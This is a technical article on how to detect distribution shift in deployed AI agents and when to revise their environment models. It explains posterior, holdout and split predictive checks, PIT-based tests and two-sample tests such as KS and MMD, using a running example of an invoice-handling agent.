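# Detecting distribution shift in deployed AI agents and deciding when to revise their environment models

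## Environment models and how deployment can depart from them

An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a large language model, that works on a task over several steps by calling software tools, reading the results and exchanging messages with people. Developers assess an agent before they release it, and any assessment involves an environment model, which is a description of the conditions the agent will work in, including which requests arrive, how tools and people respond, and how often things fail. The environment model may be a document or a program, or it may be implicit in the choice of test cases. The results of the assessment apply to deployment to the extent that the environment model is accurate there. A distribution shift occurs when the probabilities of these events in deployment differ from those during assessment, and even a careful assessment may then be out of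 date.

An office agent might handle a company's invoices. It opens each one, looks up the matching order in the accounting system, asks a colleague when something is unclear, and then either schedules payment or passes the invoice to a person for review. Its developers assessed it and report that it mishandles about 1% of invoices.

### Forms of environment model

The simplest environment model is a test set, say 2,000 past invoices with the correct decision for each. Using the agent's score to predict its performance in deployment assumes that future invoices will come from the same sources in the same proportions. A test set doesn't respond to what the agent does, so developers often add a simulator, in which a program stands in for the accounting system and a second language model plays the colleague. Replayed conversations, which the agent continues from a recorded point, fall between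 a test set and a simulator. A probability model specifies how often events occur in the environment, for instance that 3% of invoices lack an order number and that one lookup in 500 times out.

Engineers of vehicles and robots commonly specify the conditions under which a system is meant to operate, called its operational design domain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, stress that safety claims hold only within this domain. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the car's vision system may still not have learned the rare sign because the training images hardly included it. The invoice agent's domain might be invoices in English or German, from registered suppliers, for less than €50,000. These conditions don't specify how often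 each kind of invoice arrives, so the mix can change greatly while every invoice stays within the limits.

A world model is an environment model that a neural network has learned, and the agent usually uses it to predict what happens next. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) points out that good prediction is not enough to support a safety claim. A network can learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers also need to know how safety changes when visibility itself gets worse, and at what point their claim stops applying.

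### A safety claim that rests openly on a model

Most assessments leave the environment model implicit. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose making it one of three explicit components. They call it a world model, using the term more broadly than above to mean any mathematical description of how the agent's outputs affect the world, whether people wrote it or a machine learned it. The second component, a safety specification, defines which effects are acceptable. The third, a verifier, produces a proof that the agent satisfies the specification with respect to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does. For the invoice agent, the specification might limit the yearly probability of paying an unapproved account, and the verifier would derive that limit from stated probabilities for invoices, lookups and replies.

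"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, where assumptions about the world are only implicit in the training data, through black-box simulators (level 1) and causal models that human experts have fully audited (level 3), to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world and no model is needed. Below level 5, any guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. The paper calculates that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is 98% over 20 steps and 37% over 1,000.

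The obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty, and that every other safety strategy also relies on assumptions about the world, only less visibly. The second answer is fair, but the assumptions may still be false. They also say we should assume distribution shift will occur, partly because powerful AI creates new situations. They give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million test miles safely. If human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, those miles may no longer be good evidence that the car is safe.

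The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach. In May 2026 its programme director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on such a verified route to deployment had become less likely, and the agency moved money towards tools for formal modelling and proof. The revised plan includes run-time monitoring, which checks whether incoming observations fit the mathematical model of the environment and is needed even when there is a proof.

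### The probability of a trajectory

A trajectory is the full record of one run: observations, actions, tool results and outcome. Write x₀ for the starting input, aₜ for the agent's action at step t, oₜ₊₁ for the environment's response to it, and hₜ for everything the agent has seen up to step t. The probability of a trajectory τ, up to the grading of its outcome, is then

P(τ) = p(x₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) × p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

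where the product runs over all steps. The first factor belongs to the world that sends invoices, π belongs to the agent, and the last factor belongs to the tools and people that respond. A grader (a person, a program or another AI model) then labels the run good or bad, which adds a factor g(y | τ) for the label y.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide one step of interaction more finely, into five components: the starting state, the way a state becomes an observation, the implementation of the agent's policy, the dynamics of the environment, and the reward. They argue that a claim of robustness covers only the components tested. In published results for simulated robot hands, one method lost 30% of its performance under strong colour changes and 81% under a strong change of camera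 view.

Small changes accumulate over a run because the factors multiply. If each of 20 tool responses is correct with probability 0.99, all 20 are correct in 82% of runs. If that probability drops to 0.97, all 20 are correct in only 54% of runs. Errors can also cause further errors. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes shifts for tool-using agents as cascading, where an early misreading of the request can start a wrong chain of tool calls and the mistakes compound.

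### What can change

**Inputs.** The company buys a Polish subsidiary, and Polish invoices start to arrive. The mix of invoices has changed, but the right way to handle any given invoice has not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If x is the input and y is the correct outcome, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same.

**Frequencies of outcomes.** Label shift occurs when p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. For example, fraudulent invoices might rise from one in 1,000 to one in 100, while honest and fraudulent invoices each look the same as before. An agent that still misses one fraud in twenty would then let through ten fraudulent invoices in every 20,000 invoices, up from one. A doubtful-looking invoice is also more likely to be fraudulent than before, so a threshold for human review that was sensible at the old rate may now be too lax. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification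 data under label shift* (2020) notes that such a change often points to something worth knowing in its own right, which here might be a new gang of fraudsters.

A dynamics shift is a change in how the environment responds to the same action. For example, the agent asks the accounting system for one supplier's unpaid invoices, but after an update the system ignores the "unpaid" filter and returns all of that supplier's invoices without an error message. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) calls this a silent API failure (an API is the interface through which one program calls another) and measures such failures in 15 real APIs. The counterpart for single decisions is concept shift, where p(y | x) changes. If the finance department lowers the threshold for requiring a second signature from €10,000 to €5,000, a €7,000 invoice that the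 agent was allowed to pay last month now needs a second signature.

An automatic validator can't detect a plausible wrong number, but some interface changes are easier to notice. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) covers renamed parameters, outdated examples and added distractor tools, none of which change what the tools mean. An automatic validator could detect 20 of the 22 resulting failures on one benchmark and all 45 on another.

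**The agent.** The invoice agent runs on a language model hosted by an outside provider. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that providers change model weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure while the model's address stays the same, and cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. Wibowo and colleagues count a change in numerical precision or hardware as a shift, but not the ordinary updates of an agent that is still learning. That distinction matters less for an assessment, because either kind of change produces a different agent from the one tested.

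Another language model, the grader, scores the agent's work each night. Its provider updates it, the new version is stricter about missing notes, and the scores fall although the agent handles invoices exactly as before. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, notes that a team can then roll back a healthy product or dismiss a real decline as "just the judge". A new grader can also make the scores less informative. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that switching from one version of the Mistral model to the next put 93% of scores on a single value, which leaves hardly any room to tell good work from bad.

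### Harmful and harmless shifts

Suppose the agent mishandles 0.7% of typed invoices, whether they are in Polish or English, and 30% of handwritten ones. The failure rate doesn't change if Polish invoices grow to 40% of the inbox, but it rises from 1.0% to 2.5% if handwritten invoices grow from 1% to 6%, which is a much smaller shift.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines a shift as harmful once R̄ₜ > R₀ + ε. Here R₀ is the expected loss under the assessed conditions, R̄ₜ is the average expected loss from the start of deployment to time t, and ε is a tolerance that somebody has to choose. Because the average includes all the time since deployment, a late change takes time to push it past the limit. If the failure rate stays at the assessed 1% for 90 days and then jumps to 5%, with a tolerance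 of one percentage point, the average takes another 30 days to reach the limit, even for an observer who knows every rate exactly.

Detectors that use only inputs measure how far the data have moved, which is a poor guide to harm. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on 14 datasets for models that classify rows of a table, and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. On a dataset of adult incomes, accuracy rose by 9.4 points, yet 12 of the 15 existing detectors raised an alarm on nearly every batch. Their own detector raised no alarm there but did so on at least 98% of batches from a bank's marketing data, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, below the threshold for harm. They explain that this weakness can't be eliminated entirely, because accuracy depends on how much probability moves onto inputs the model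 gets wrong, while a detector without the correct answers responds to movement anywhere.

### Why steady inputs prove little

The reverse error, missing a real change, is more dangerous. When the finance department lowers its signature limit, the invoices in the inbox are the same as the month before. Any statistic computed from the invoices alone has the same distribution under the old and new rules, so a test built on it will raise an alarm equally often whether or not the rule has changed. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) accordingly limits detection without labels to cases where the inputs also change. An agent's log contains tool responses as well as the starting input, so the log would show a lookup that suddenly returns three times as many invoices. It does not contain the correct decision, which someone has to supply.

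Two changes can also hide each other. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, at first 70% of an agent's runs begin on the left and 30% on the right, and the camera reports the side correctly. Later the proportions are reversed, and the camera swaps left and right. The agent observes "left" at the start of 70% of runs in both periods, although both the world and the camera have changed. The difference can be detected only when the agent moves.

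### Wrong from the start, or wrong since

An environment model can differ from reality even when nothing has changed. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model normally plays the customer. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers gave complete details at the start and seldom pushed back, and only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of the people's. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a smaller comparison on the benchmark's retail tasks, found that the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulator. Simulation overestimated the agent's success on moderately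 difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones.

If the invoice agent's simulated colleague always replies with a full order number, but the real one writes "same as last time", the environment model was wrong from the first day. Comparing week 20 with week 1 won't reveal this, because the colleague has always written like that, but comparing week 1 with the simulator will reveal it at once. The reference data, the records a check compares new ones with, therefore determine whether it can detect a model that was always wrong or one that became wrong later. The remedies also differ, because a model that was always wrong casts doubt on the original assessment, while one that became wrong later leaves that assessment sound for its time but raises the question of whether to renew it.

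### The vocabulary of testing

Suppose reviewers check all 500 invoices from one week and find 10 failures, when they would expect 5 at the assessed failure rate of 1%. The null hypothesis is the statement being tested, in this case that the failure rate is still 1%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Here, it is the probability of 10 or more failures, which is about 0.03. It is not the probability that nothing has changed, which would also depend on how common changes are.

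A monitoring rule specifies when such numbers should trigger an alarm. A false alarm is one raised when nothing relevant has changed. Power is the probability of an alarm when a change of a given size has happened, and detection delay is the time between the change and the alarm. The table compares two rules for the invoice agent, which raise an alarm at 10 and 13 failures a week.

| | Alarm at 10 failures | Alarm at 13 failures |
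|---|---|---|
| False alarm in a given week | 3% | 0.2% |
| At least one false alarm in a year | about 80% | about 10% |
| Weekly power if the failure rate doubles to 2% | 54% | 21% |
| Average detection delay in that case | just under 2 weeks | nearly 5 weeks |

With the same data, reducing false alarms lowers the chance of detecting a real change and lengthens the time needed to detect it. Smaller changes also take longer to detect. If the rate rises only to 1.5%, the first rule needs four and a half weeks on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives the same pattern for its own method, with an expected delay that depends inversely on the rise in loss.

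The second row of the table shows how quickly a modest weekly error rate adds up. Teams that test after every new observation do no better. Li applied a common industry check, a test at the 5% level on a rolling window, to streams of grader scores with no distribution shift. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams.

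## Predictive checks: would the model have produced these data?

The tests above use only the failure rate. If the environment model can generate data, a predictive check can test many of its other implications. The team simulates many datasets from the model and compares them with the real records. If the real records differ in some respect from nearly all the simulated datasets, the model is probably wrong in that respect.

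### A check step by step

Suppose the invoice agent's lookups in the accounting system failed 100 times during 20 days of assessment. Developers usually start by modelling such counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant rate λ and has a variance equal to its mean. They don't know λ exactly, so they describe their uncertainty with a probability distribution, called the prior before they have seen the data and the posterior afterwards. In the Gamma-Poisson model, the prior is a gamma distribution, and so is the posterior. With a prior that carries almost no information, the posterior for λ has a mean of 5 failures a day and a standard deviation of 0.5.

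During one week of deployment, the daily numbers of failed lookups are 0, 0, 14, 0, 1, 0 and 20. The check has five steps:

1. Fit the model to the reference data, here the 20 days of assessment, to obtain the posterior for λ.
2. Draw one value of λ from the posterior, say 5.3.
3. Simulate a replicated dataset of the same size as the real one. Seven Poisson counts at this rate might be 4, 7, 5, 3, 6, 5 and 8.
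4. Compute a discrepancy function on both the replicated week and the real week. This is a number that measures one respect in which the data could disagree with the model, such as the weekly mean.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times, and count how often the replicated value is at least as large as the real one.

Write y for the data used to fit the model, θ for its parameters, yʳᵉᵖ for a replicated dataset and d for the discrepancy function. The replicated datasets come from the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the model's predictions over the remaining uncertainty about θ:

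p(yʳᵉᵖ | y) = ∫ p(yʳᵉᵖ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

The p-value is the share of replicated datasets counted in step 5:

p = Pr( d(yʳᵉᵖ) ≥ d(yᶜʰᵉᶜᵏ) | y )

Here yᶜʰᵉᶜᵏ is the dataset being checked, in this case the data from the deployment week. A p-value near 0 or 1 means that the observed value is extreme compared with the values the model produces.

*Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2024) gives a short history of the method. In 1980 George Box compared data with the prior predictive distribution, which draws θ from the prior, before any fitting. In 1984 Donald Rubin replaced the prior with the posterior, as Irwin Guttman had proposed in 1967. In 1996 Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern added discrepancy functions that depend on the parameters as well as the data. For the failure counts, one such function is Σ(yᵢ − λ)²/λ, computed with the same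 λ for the deployment week and the replicated week. At λ = 5 it averages 7 for replicated weeks and is 84 for the deployment week.

### What a discrepancy function can detect

The result depends heavily on the choice of discrepancy. The table applies three of them to the deployment week.

| Discrepancy function | Deployment week | 95% of simulated weeks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failures per day | 5.0 | 3 to 7 | 0.51 |
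| Variance divided by mean | 14.1 | 0.2 to 2.4 | below 0.0001 |
| Days without any failure | 4 | 0 or 1 | below 0.0001 |

The variance-to-mean ratio shows that the tool no longer behaves as it did in assessment, which a team that checked only the mean would miss because the mean is exactly what the model predicts. The ratio should be about 1 for Poisson counts, and fewer than one simulated week in a hundred has a ratio above 3. In deployment the failures come in bursts. If the agent retries each failed lookup after a minute, it can cope with five scattered failures a day, but 20 in one day may mean that the accounting system was down for an hour and the retries failed too.

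Reordering the days leaves all three discrepancies unchanged, so none of them could detect that failures had moved to the last days of the month, when most invoices fall due. It therefore makes sense to derive the discrepancies from the assessment itself. If the safety claim relies on retries, for example, the number of lookups that fail twice in a row is a better choice than any of the three. Extreme values need their own discrepancies, which a later section covers. Adding discrepancies also makes false alarms more likely. When the model is right, 20 independent checks at the 5% level raise at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

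With enough data, a model that is wrong by a trivial amount will fail a test based on a p-value, because a p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) uses a tolerance band instead. Its procedure draws 2,000 parameter sets from the posterior, simulates a full dataset from each, and subtracts the observed group mean of a statistic from each simulated mean. The model passes on that statistic if more than 97.5% of the differences lie within ±0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fails if fewer than 2.5% do. Otherwise the result is undecided. A tolerance band is useful in monitoring because someone must state in advance how large a mismatch would matter, as with the tolerance ε for harmful shifts. The "undecided" category is also useful, because a wide spread of simulated values often means only that there are too few data.

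### The same data used twice

The tool-failure example fits the model to one set of days and checks it on another. In the original form of the posterior predictive check, yᶜʰᵉᶜᵏ is y itself, so the same data are used to fit the model and to check it. Statisticians call this double use, and it can make a check worthless.

The clearest case is a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and known variance σ², where the discrepancy is the sample mean. With a flat prior and n measurements whose mean is ȳ, the posterior for μ is normal, centred on ȳ, with variance σ²/n. The mean of a replicated dataset is also normal and centred on ȳ, but its variance is 2σ²/n, half from uncertainty about μ and half from the new sample. Since this distribution is symmetric around ȳ, half of the replicated means exceed ȳ, and the p-value is 0.5 whatever the data. Moran and colleagues show that with any other normal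 prior the p-value approaches 0.5 as n grows. This happens even if the data come from a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that the sample mean does not converge.

A team would have a similar problem if it refitted the Gamma-Poisson model every week and checked the mean against the same week's data. If failures rose to 12 a day, the refitted model would predict about 12 a day, so the p-value would be close to 0.5. Under the model fitted during assessment, 84 failures in a week would be seven standard deviations above the expected 35.

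A check whose p-value is always 0.5 has no power to detect a wrong model. It is also uncalibrated, because a calibrated p-value is uniformly distributed when the model is right and so falls below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time. Most same-data checks are less extreme, but their p-values still bunch around 0.5, to a degree that depends on how strongly the discrepancy is correlated with the fitted parameters. The sample mean almost completely determines the fitted rate, whereas the variance-to-mean ratio is nearly unrelated to it, so even a same-data check of that ratio would have detected the bursts.

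Some methods correct the p-value afterwards. The analyst simulates many datasets, runs the same check on each, and ranks the real p-value among the simulated ones. This restores calibration, but Moran and colleagues prove for two such methods that, in the normal-mean example, the corrected p-value is also uniform when the data are Cauchy. Ranking a check's results can't distinguish a right model from a wrong one if the check itself can't.

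### Holding data back

A holdout predictive check divides the data into two parts, fits the model to one and computes the discrepancy on the other. In the normal-mean example, with n records in each part, the check compares the means of the two parts. If the model is right, their difference has the predicted variance, 2σ²/n, and the p-value is uniform. If the data are Cauchy, the difference does not tend to shrink as n grows, but its predicted spread does, so the probability of rejecting the model approaches 1. With σ = 1, a Cauchy scale of 1 and n = 100, a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the model about 91% of the time.

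Moran and colleagues prove that the holdout check is calibrated for discrepancies that are approximately normal in large samples, and test it on others by experiment. When they fitted a linear model to data with a nonlinear structure, the holdout check rejected the model in 63.2% of trials and the same-data check in 12.6%. In another experiment, they fitted topic models, which describe documents as mixtures of themes, to 100,000 *New York Times* articles. As the number of topics grew to 1,000, the model began to memorise the articles. The same-data p-value stayed near 0.5 throughout, while the holdout check rejected the model once it had more than about 200 topics.

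The holdout check did not reject models with too few topics. Moran and colleagues attribute this to the models' predictive distributions, which become so spread out that the real data no longer look unusual. An environment model that allows for almost any behaviour could likewise pass a predictive check and still be useless for deriving a tight bound on the agent's failure rate.

Holding data back also leaves less for fitting and for checking, which can reduce power, and the p-value depends on how the analyst divides the data. These problems largely disappear in monitoring, because fresh deployment data are a natural holdout. The team can fit the environment model to all the assessment records and check it on records that didn't exist at the time. A holdout check within the assessment data is still useful, for example fitting the model to ten of the 20 days and checking it on the other ten.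 If the model passes this check but fails in deployment, a change is the likelier explanation, whereas a model that fails both was probably wrong from the start.

However, deployment records are rarely independent. One outage can affect hundreds of runs, and a model that assumes those runs are independent will produce p-values that are far too small. Dependence also makes it harder to hold out part of a dataset for checking, because the held-out part shares information with the rest. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* when mapping underground rock from the travel times of seismic waves, where nearby measurements are closely related and each model evaluation takes a lot of computation.

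One proposed test needs no holdout data. It fits the model twice, once in the usual Bayesian way and once as a mixture in which each observation may have its own parameter value. If the model is right, both fits should settle on the same value as data accumulate. If it is wrong, the mixture typically stays spread out. For the deployment week, the mixture would put some weight on rates near 0 and some on rates around 17, while the ordinary posterior would concentrate near 5. The test works only when a mixture would describe the data better than any single parameter value. Mixing Poisson distributions always increases the variance relative to the mean, so the test could not detect failure counts that vary less than the model predicts.

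### Many small splits

A single holdout check can have limited power however much data there are. Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, independently developed the same method and worked out when this happens. The difficult case is a model that gets the average value of the discrepancy right and its variability wrong. Let ρ be the true standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by the one the model predicts. For the mean of Poisson or normal data, the power of a two-sided check at the 5% level approaches

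2Φ(−1.96/ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For counts as irregular as those in the deployment week, ρ² is about 14 and the power is 60%. A burst-prone tool produces weekly means that jump around more than the model predicts, so the mean often fails the check, but in some weeks it happens to land near 5. If ρ is below 1, meaning that the data are more regular than predicted, the power is close to zero.

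Their divided check splits the data into k groups, runs a separate holdout check within each, and tests whether the k p-values are uniformly distributed. It does this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A wrong model produces p-values that bunch in the middle or at the ends, and with enough groups the test will detect either pattern.

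Li and Huggins tried this on a Gamma-Poisson model similar to the one above. They generated counts with a mean of 2 and a variance about 200 times as large, and used the sample mean as the discrepancy. The same-data check had almost no power. As the data grew, the power of the single split levelled off at about 0.9, as the formula predicts, while the power of the divided check approached 1. The divided check also detected counts that were clearly too regular, where the single split had power near zero.

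The number of groups has to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of records, or the test rejects correct models too often. For well-behaved models, Li and Huggins suggest dividing N records into N^0.49 groups, which for 5,000 records means 65 groups of about 77. They recommend the single split when data are scarce or the model is badly wrong, and the divided check for large datasets and subtler errors. Fitting on half of each group is safest, since fitting on a tenth or nine-tenths caused too many false rejections even with 5,000 records.

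Records in time order can be split by interpolation, which alternates fitting and checking periods throughout the log, or by extrapolation, which fits the model to the early records and checks it on the later ones. Li and Huggins suggest interpolation for describing a fixed dataset and extrapolation for longer-term prediction. Extrapolation is also better for detecting a change in the environment, because alternating periods would put records from the new conditions into both the fitting and checking data.

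### Checking one record at a time

All the checks so far reduce a dataset to one number, but an analyst can also locate each record in its own predictive distribution. The probability integral transform (PIT) of an observation is the probability, under the model, of a value no larger than the one observed. If the model is right, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For counts, the cumulative probability jumps at each whole number, so the analyst picks a random point within the jump at the observed count. In the deployment week, all seven PIT values lie below 0.05 or above 0.99, which reveals the bursts even if nobody thought to compute the variance-to-mean ratio.

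The leave-one-out version predicts each record from a model fitted to all the others, which avoids using the same record to fit and check a model without giving up half the data. Refitting the model for every record would be slow, so software usually approximates the result by reweighting draws from a single fit. Any two leave-one-out fits share nearly all their data, so the PIT values are not independent. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, show that this dependence grows stronger as the model becomes more complex relative to the amount of data, and that standard tests for uniformity then reject too rarely. In their simulations with correct models, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level rejected at most 0.2% of the time.

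Tesso and Vehtari propose three tests that compute a separate p-value pᵢ for each PIT value, or for its rank or position in the sorted list, and then combine them with the statistic

T = (1/n) Σ tan((0.5 − pᵢ)π)

If pᵢ is uniform, each term follows a Cauchy distribution. Correlation between the terms has little effect on the far tail of their average, so the analyst can get an approximate overall p-value without knowing how the terms depend on one another. The PIET-C test, which works directly on the PIT values, rejected correct models between 4.7% and 5.2% of the time. The other two tests were often too conservative with complex models. An accompanying graph colours the parts of the distribution that contribute most to a rejection, which gives the team a place to start looking for the problem.

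PIET-C was much more powerful than existing methods when the real data had heavier tails than the model. When the data had lighter tails, the power of all three new tests fell to zero. For PIET-C, this is because a PIT value u has the p-value 2·min(u, 1 − u), which is small only when u is near 0 or 1, and light-tailed data produce few such values. Failing to detect lighter tails is usually less worrying for a safety assessment, because a model that overestimates the frequency of extreme events tends to be cautious. The overestimate can still be a problem if it leads the team to send far too many invoices to a person for review.

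### Neural simulators

Some simulators are neural networks that turn a few random numbers, called latent variables, into a synthetic record such as an invoice. Developers usually train them with a simple prior for the latent variables, often a normal distribution. The latent values inferred from real records may follow a quite different distribution, such as one with clusters, and synthetic records generated from the prior then look unrealistic. A common remedy is to keep the trained network but draw the latent variables from the distribution inferred from real records, called the aggregated posterior.

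Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, developed a check for this two-stage procedure. The check splits the data into three parts: one to train the network, one to estimate the distribution of the latent variables, and one to compare with the synthetic records. It is calibrated if the procedure reproduces the mean and spread of the discrepancy accurately enough. This generally requires the comparison set to be small relative to the other two, because a large enough one would reveal even slight estimation errors.

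The first test used probabilistic principal component analysis, a simple model with a linear relation between latent variables and data. The true latent variables formed two clusters, but the model assumed a single normal distribution. Synthetic data drawn from the assumed prior almost always failed the check, while data drawn from the aggregated posterior gave approximately uniform p-values. A simulator can therefore still be usable when its assumption about latent variables is wrong, provided the data contain enough information to recover the latent values.

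The results were less consistent for variational autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress records and recreate them. Dutta and Moran found uniform p-values for daily returns of two stock indices and for images of handwritten digits when they resampled latent values from real records. For synthetic heavy-tailed data, the p-values clustered near 0 and 1, possibly because of errors in training or approximation. A team that checks a neural simulator at the 5% level therefore can't assume a 5% false alarm rate, and should measure the rate on data from normal operation.

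### Language models as the predictive distribution

The simulated colleague who answers the invoice agent's questions is a language model with some real replies in its prompt. It has no explicit parameters such as λ for the team to draw from a posterior. *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, 2024) shows how to run a predictive check anyway, by letting the model continue the list of examples in its prompt with examples of its own. A long continuation narrows down what kind of data the model is producing, so it stands in for a single draw of the parameters.

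The procedure starts with n real examples. The model generates more examples until there are N in total, then generates a replicated dataset of n examples with all N in its prompt. The discrepancy is the average negative log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), which is high for text to which the model assigns low probability. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the replicated data are at least as improbable as held-out real examples. Jesson and colleagues prove that with infinitely long continuations this equals the ordinary posterior predictive p-value if, among other conditions, the order of the examples doesn't matter. Successive messages in a conversation don't meet that condition, although separate conversations might.

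Jesson and colleagues tested whether a low p-value identifies tasks that a model can't do. Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023, was good at judging the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news stories, but did little better than guessing when deciding whether two medical questions meant the same thing. At every significance level they tried, the check was better than chance at identifying tasks the model couldn't do. A version that needs less computation, because it skips the continuations and uses only the original n examples, raised fewer false alarms but missed more of these tasks. They recommend the full version where errors are risky, partly because it also gives low p-values when the prompt contains too few examples.

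The language experiments used only 20 repetitions, so the p-value could change only in steps of 0.05. The test is also one-sided, so a wrong simulation of a colleague will pass if the real colleague's replies are more predictable than the simulated ones. A second discrepancy measure, such as the share of short replies, would detect some of these cases.

Language models can also write the environment model, as a program that specifies probabilities. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) warns that a statistically wrong model can pass the usual test of generated code, which is whether it runs and returns numbers. The paper instead tests these programs automatically with posterior predictive checks and related diagnostics, and feeds the results back to guide repairs.

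### What a failure or a pass establishes

A failed check can mean that the environment model is wrong or that its parameters were fitted badly, since the simulated data depend on both. Bad fitting is hardly a concern for the Gamma-Poisson model, whose posterior has an exact formula, but it is for complex simulators, where a neural network often estimates the posterior from simulated examples. According to *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide to these methods, a failure can mean that the network had too little training data or that the simulator is misspecified.

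The team can separate the two by generating data from the simulator with known parameter values and checking whether the fitting procedure recovers them with the right degree of uncertainty. Any error comes from the fitting, because the simulator is correct by construction in this test. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) treats such calibration tests as a separate part of validation, alongside predictive checks, tests of training convergence and comparisons with reference results.

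Passing a predictive check is weaker evidence than failing one. *Simulation-Based Inference* notes that a posterior can collapse onto the single best-fitting value and still pass perfectly. In the tool-failure example, this would mean treating λ as exactly 5 when the data leave it uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The simulated weeks would look much the same, but a bound on the yearly number of failures would be far too tight.

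A wrong model may also pass because there is too little data. If the failure rate rises from 5 to 6 a day, a one-sided check of the weekly mean at the 5% level detects the increase in only about one week in five. The records also cover only what the agent has done, so if it has never requested more than 50 invoices at once, no check of its logs can show whether the model correctly predicts the accounting system's response to a request for 5,000.

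## Comparing text, images and trajectories, and tracking prediction error

A Poisson model can describe how many lookups fail each day, but no comparable formula describes the emails, scanned invoices and tool responses in an agent's records. A two-sample test works without such a formula by comparing two sets of records directly, for instance 1,000 trajectories from the assessment and 1,000 from last week. The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution.

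### One feature at a time

The simplest approach reduces each record to a few numbers, such as the invoice amount, the length of the email and the number of tool calls, and tests each one separately. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which Li and Huggins applied to p-values, also works here. With F for the cumulative distributions, its statistic is

D = max over z of | F_ref(z) − F_new(z) |

If 40% of the reference trajectories contain at most five tool calls but only 25% of the new ones do, D is at least 0.15. With 1,000 records in each set, a D above about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level. A team that tests 20 features can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. This keeps the overall false alarm probability at or below 5% but raises the threshold for D to about 0.08.

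According to DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for checking datasets, the KS test is more sensitive to changes in the middle of a distribution than in the tails. For rare extreme events, the guide recommends the Anderson–Darling test, which gives the tails more weight.

Testing each feature separately can't detect a change in how features combine. Suppose half of all emailed invoices are large and half are marked urgent. During assessment only the small invoices were marked urgent, and now only the large ones are. Each feature has the same distribution as before, so no test of a single feature will detect the change, even though urgent requests for large payments are a classic sign of fraud.

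### Whole records

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features at once. It uses a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two records are. A common choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which equals 1 for identical records and approaches 0 as they grow further apart. For m reference records xᵢ and n new records x′ᵢ, the estimate is

MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

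The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If these averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.12. When both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages differ only by chance, and MMD² is close to zero. To judge whether 0.12 is unusually large, the team pools the records, randomly splits them into two new sets and recalculates MMD², repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these splits that produce a value at least as large as the original.

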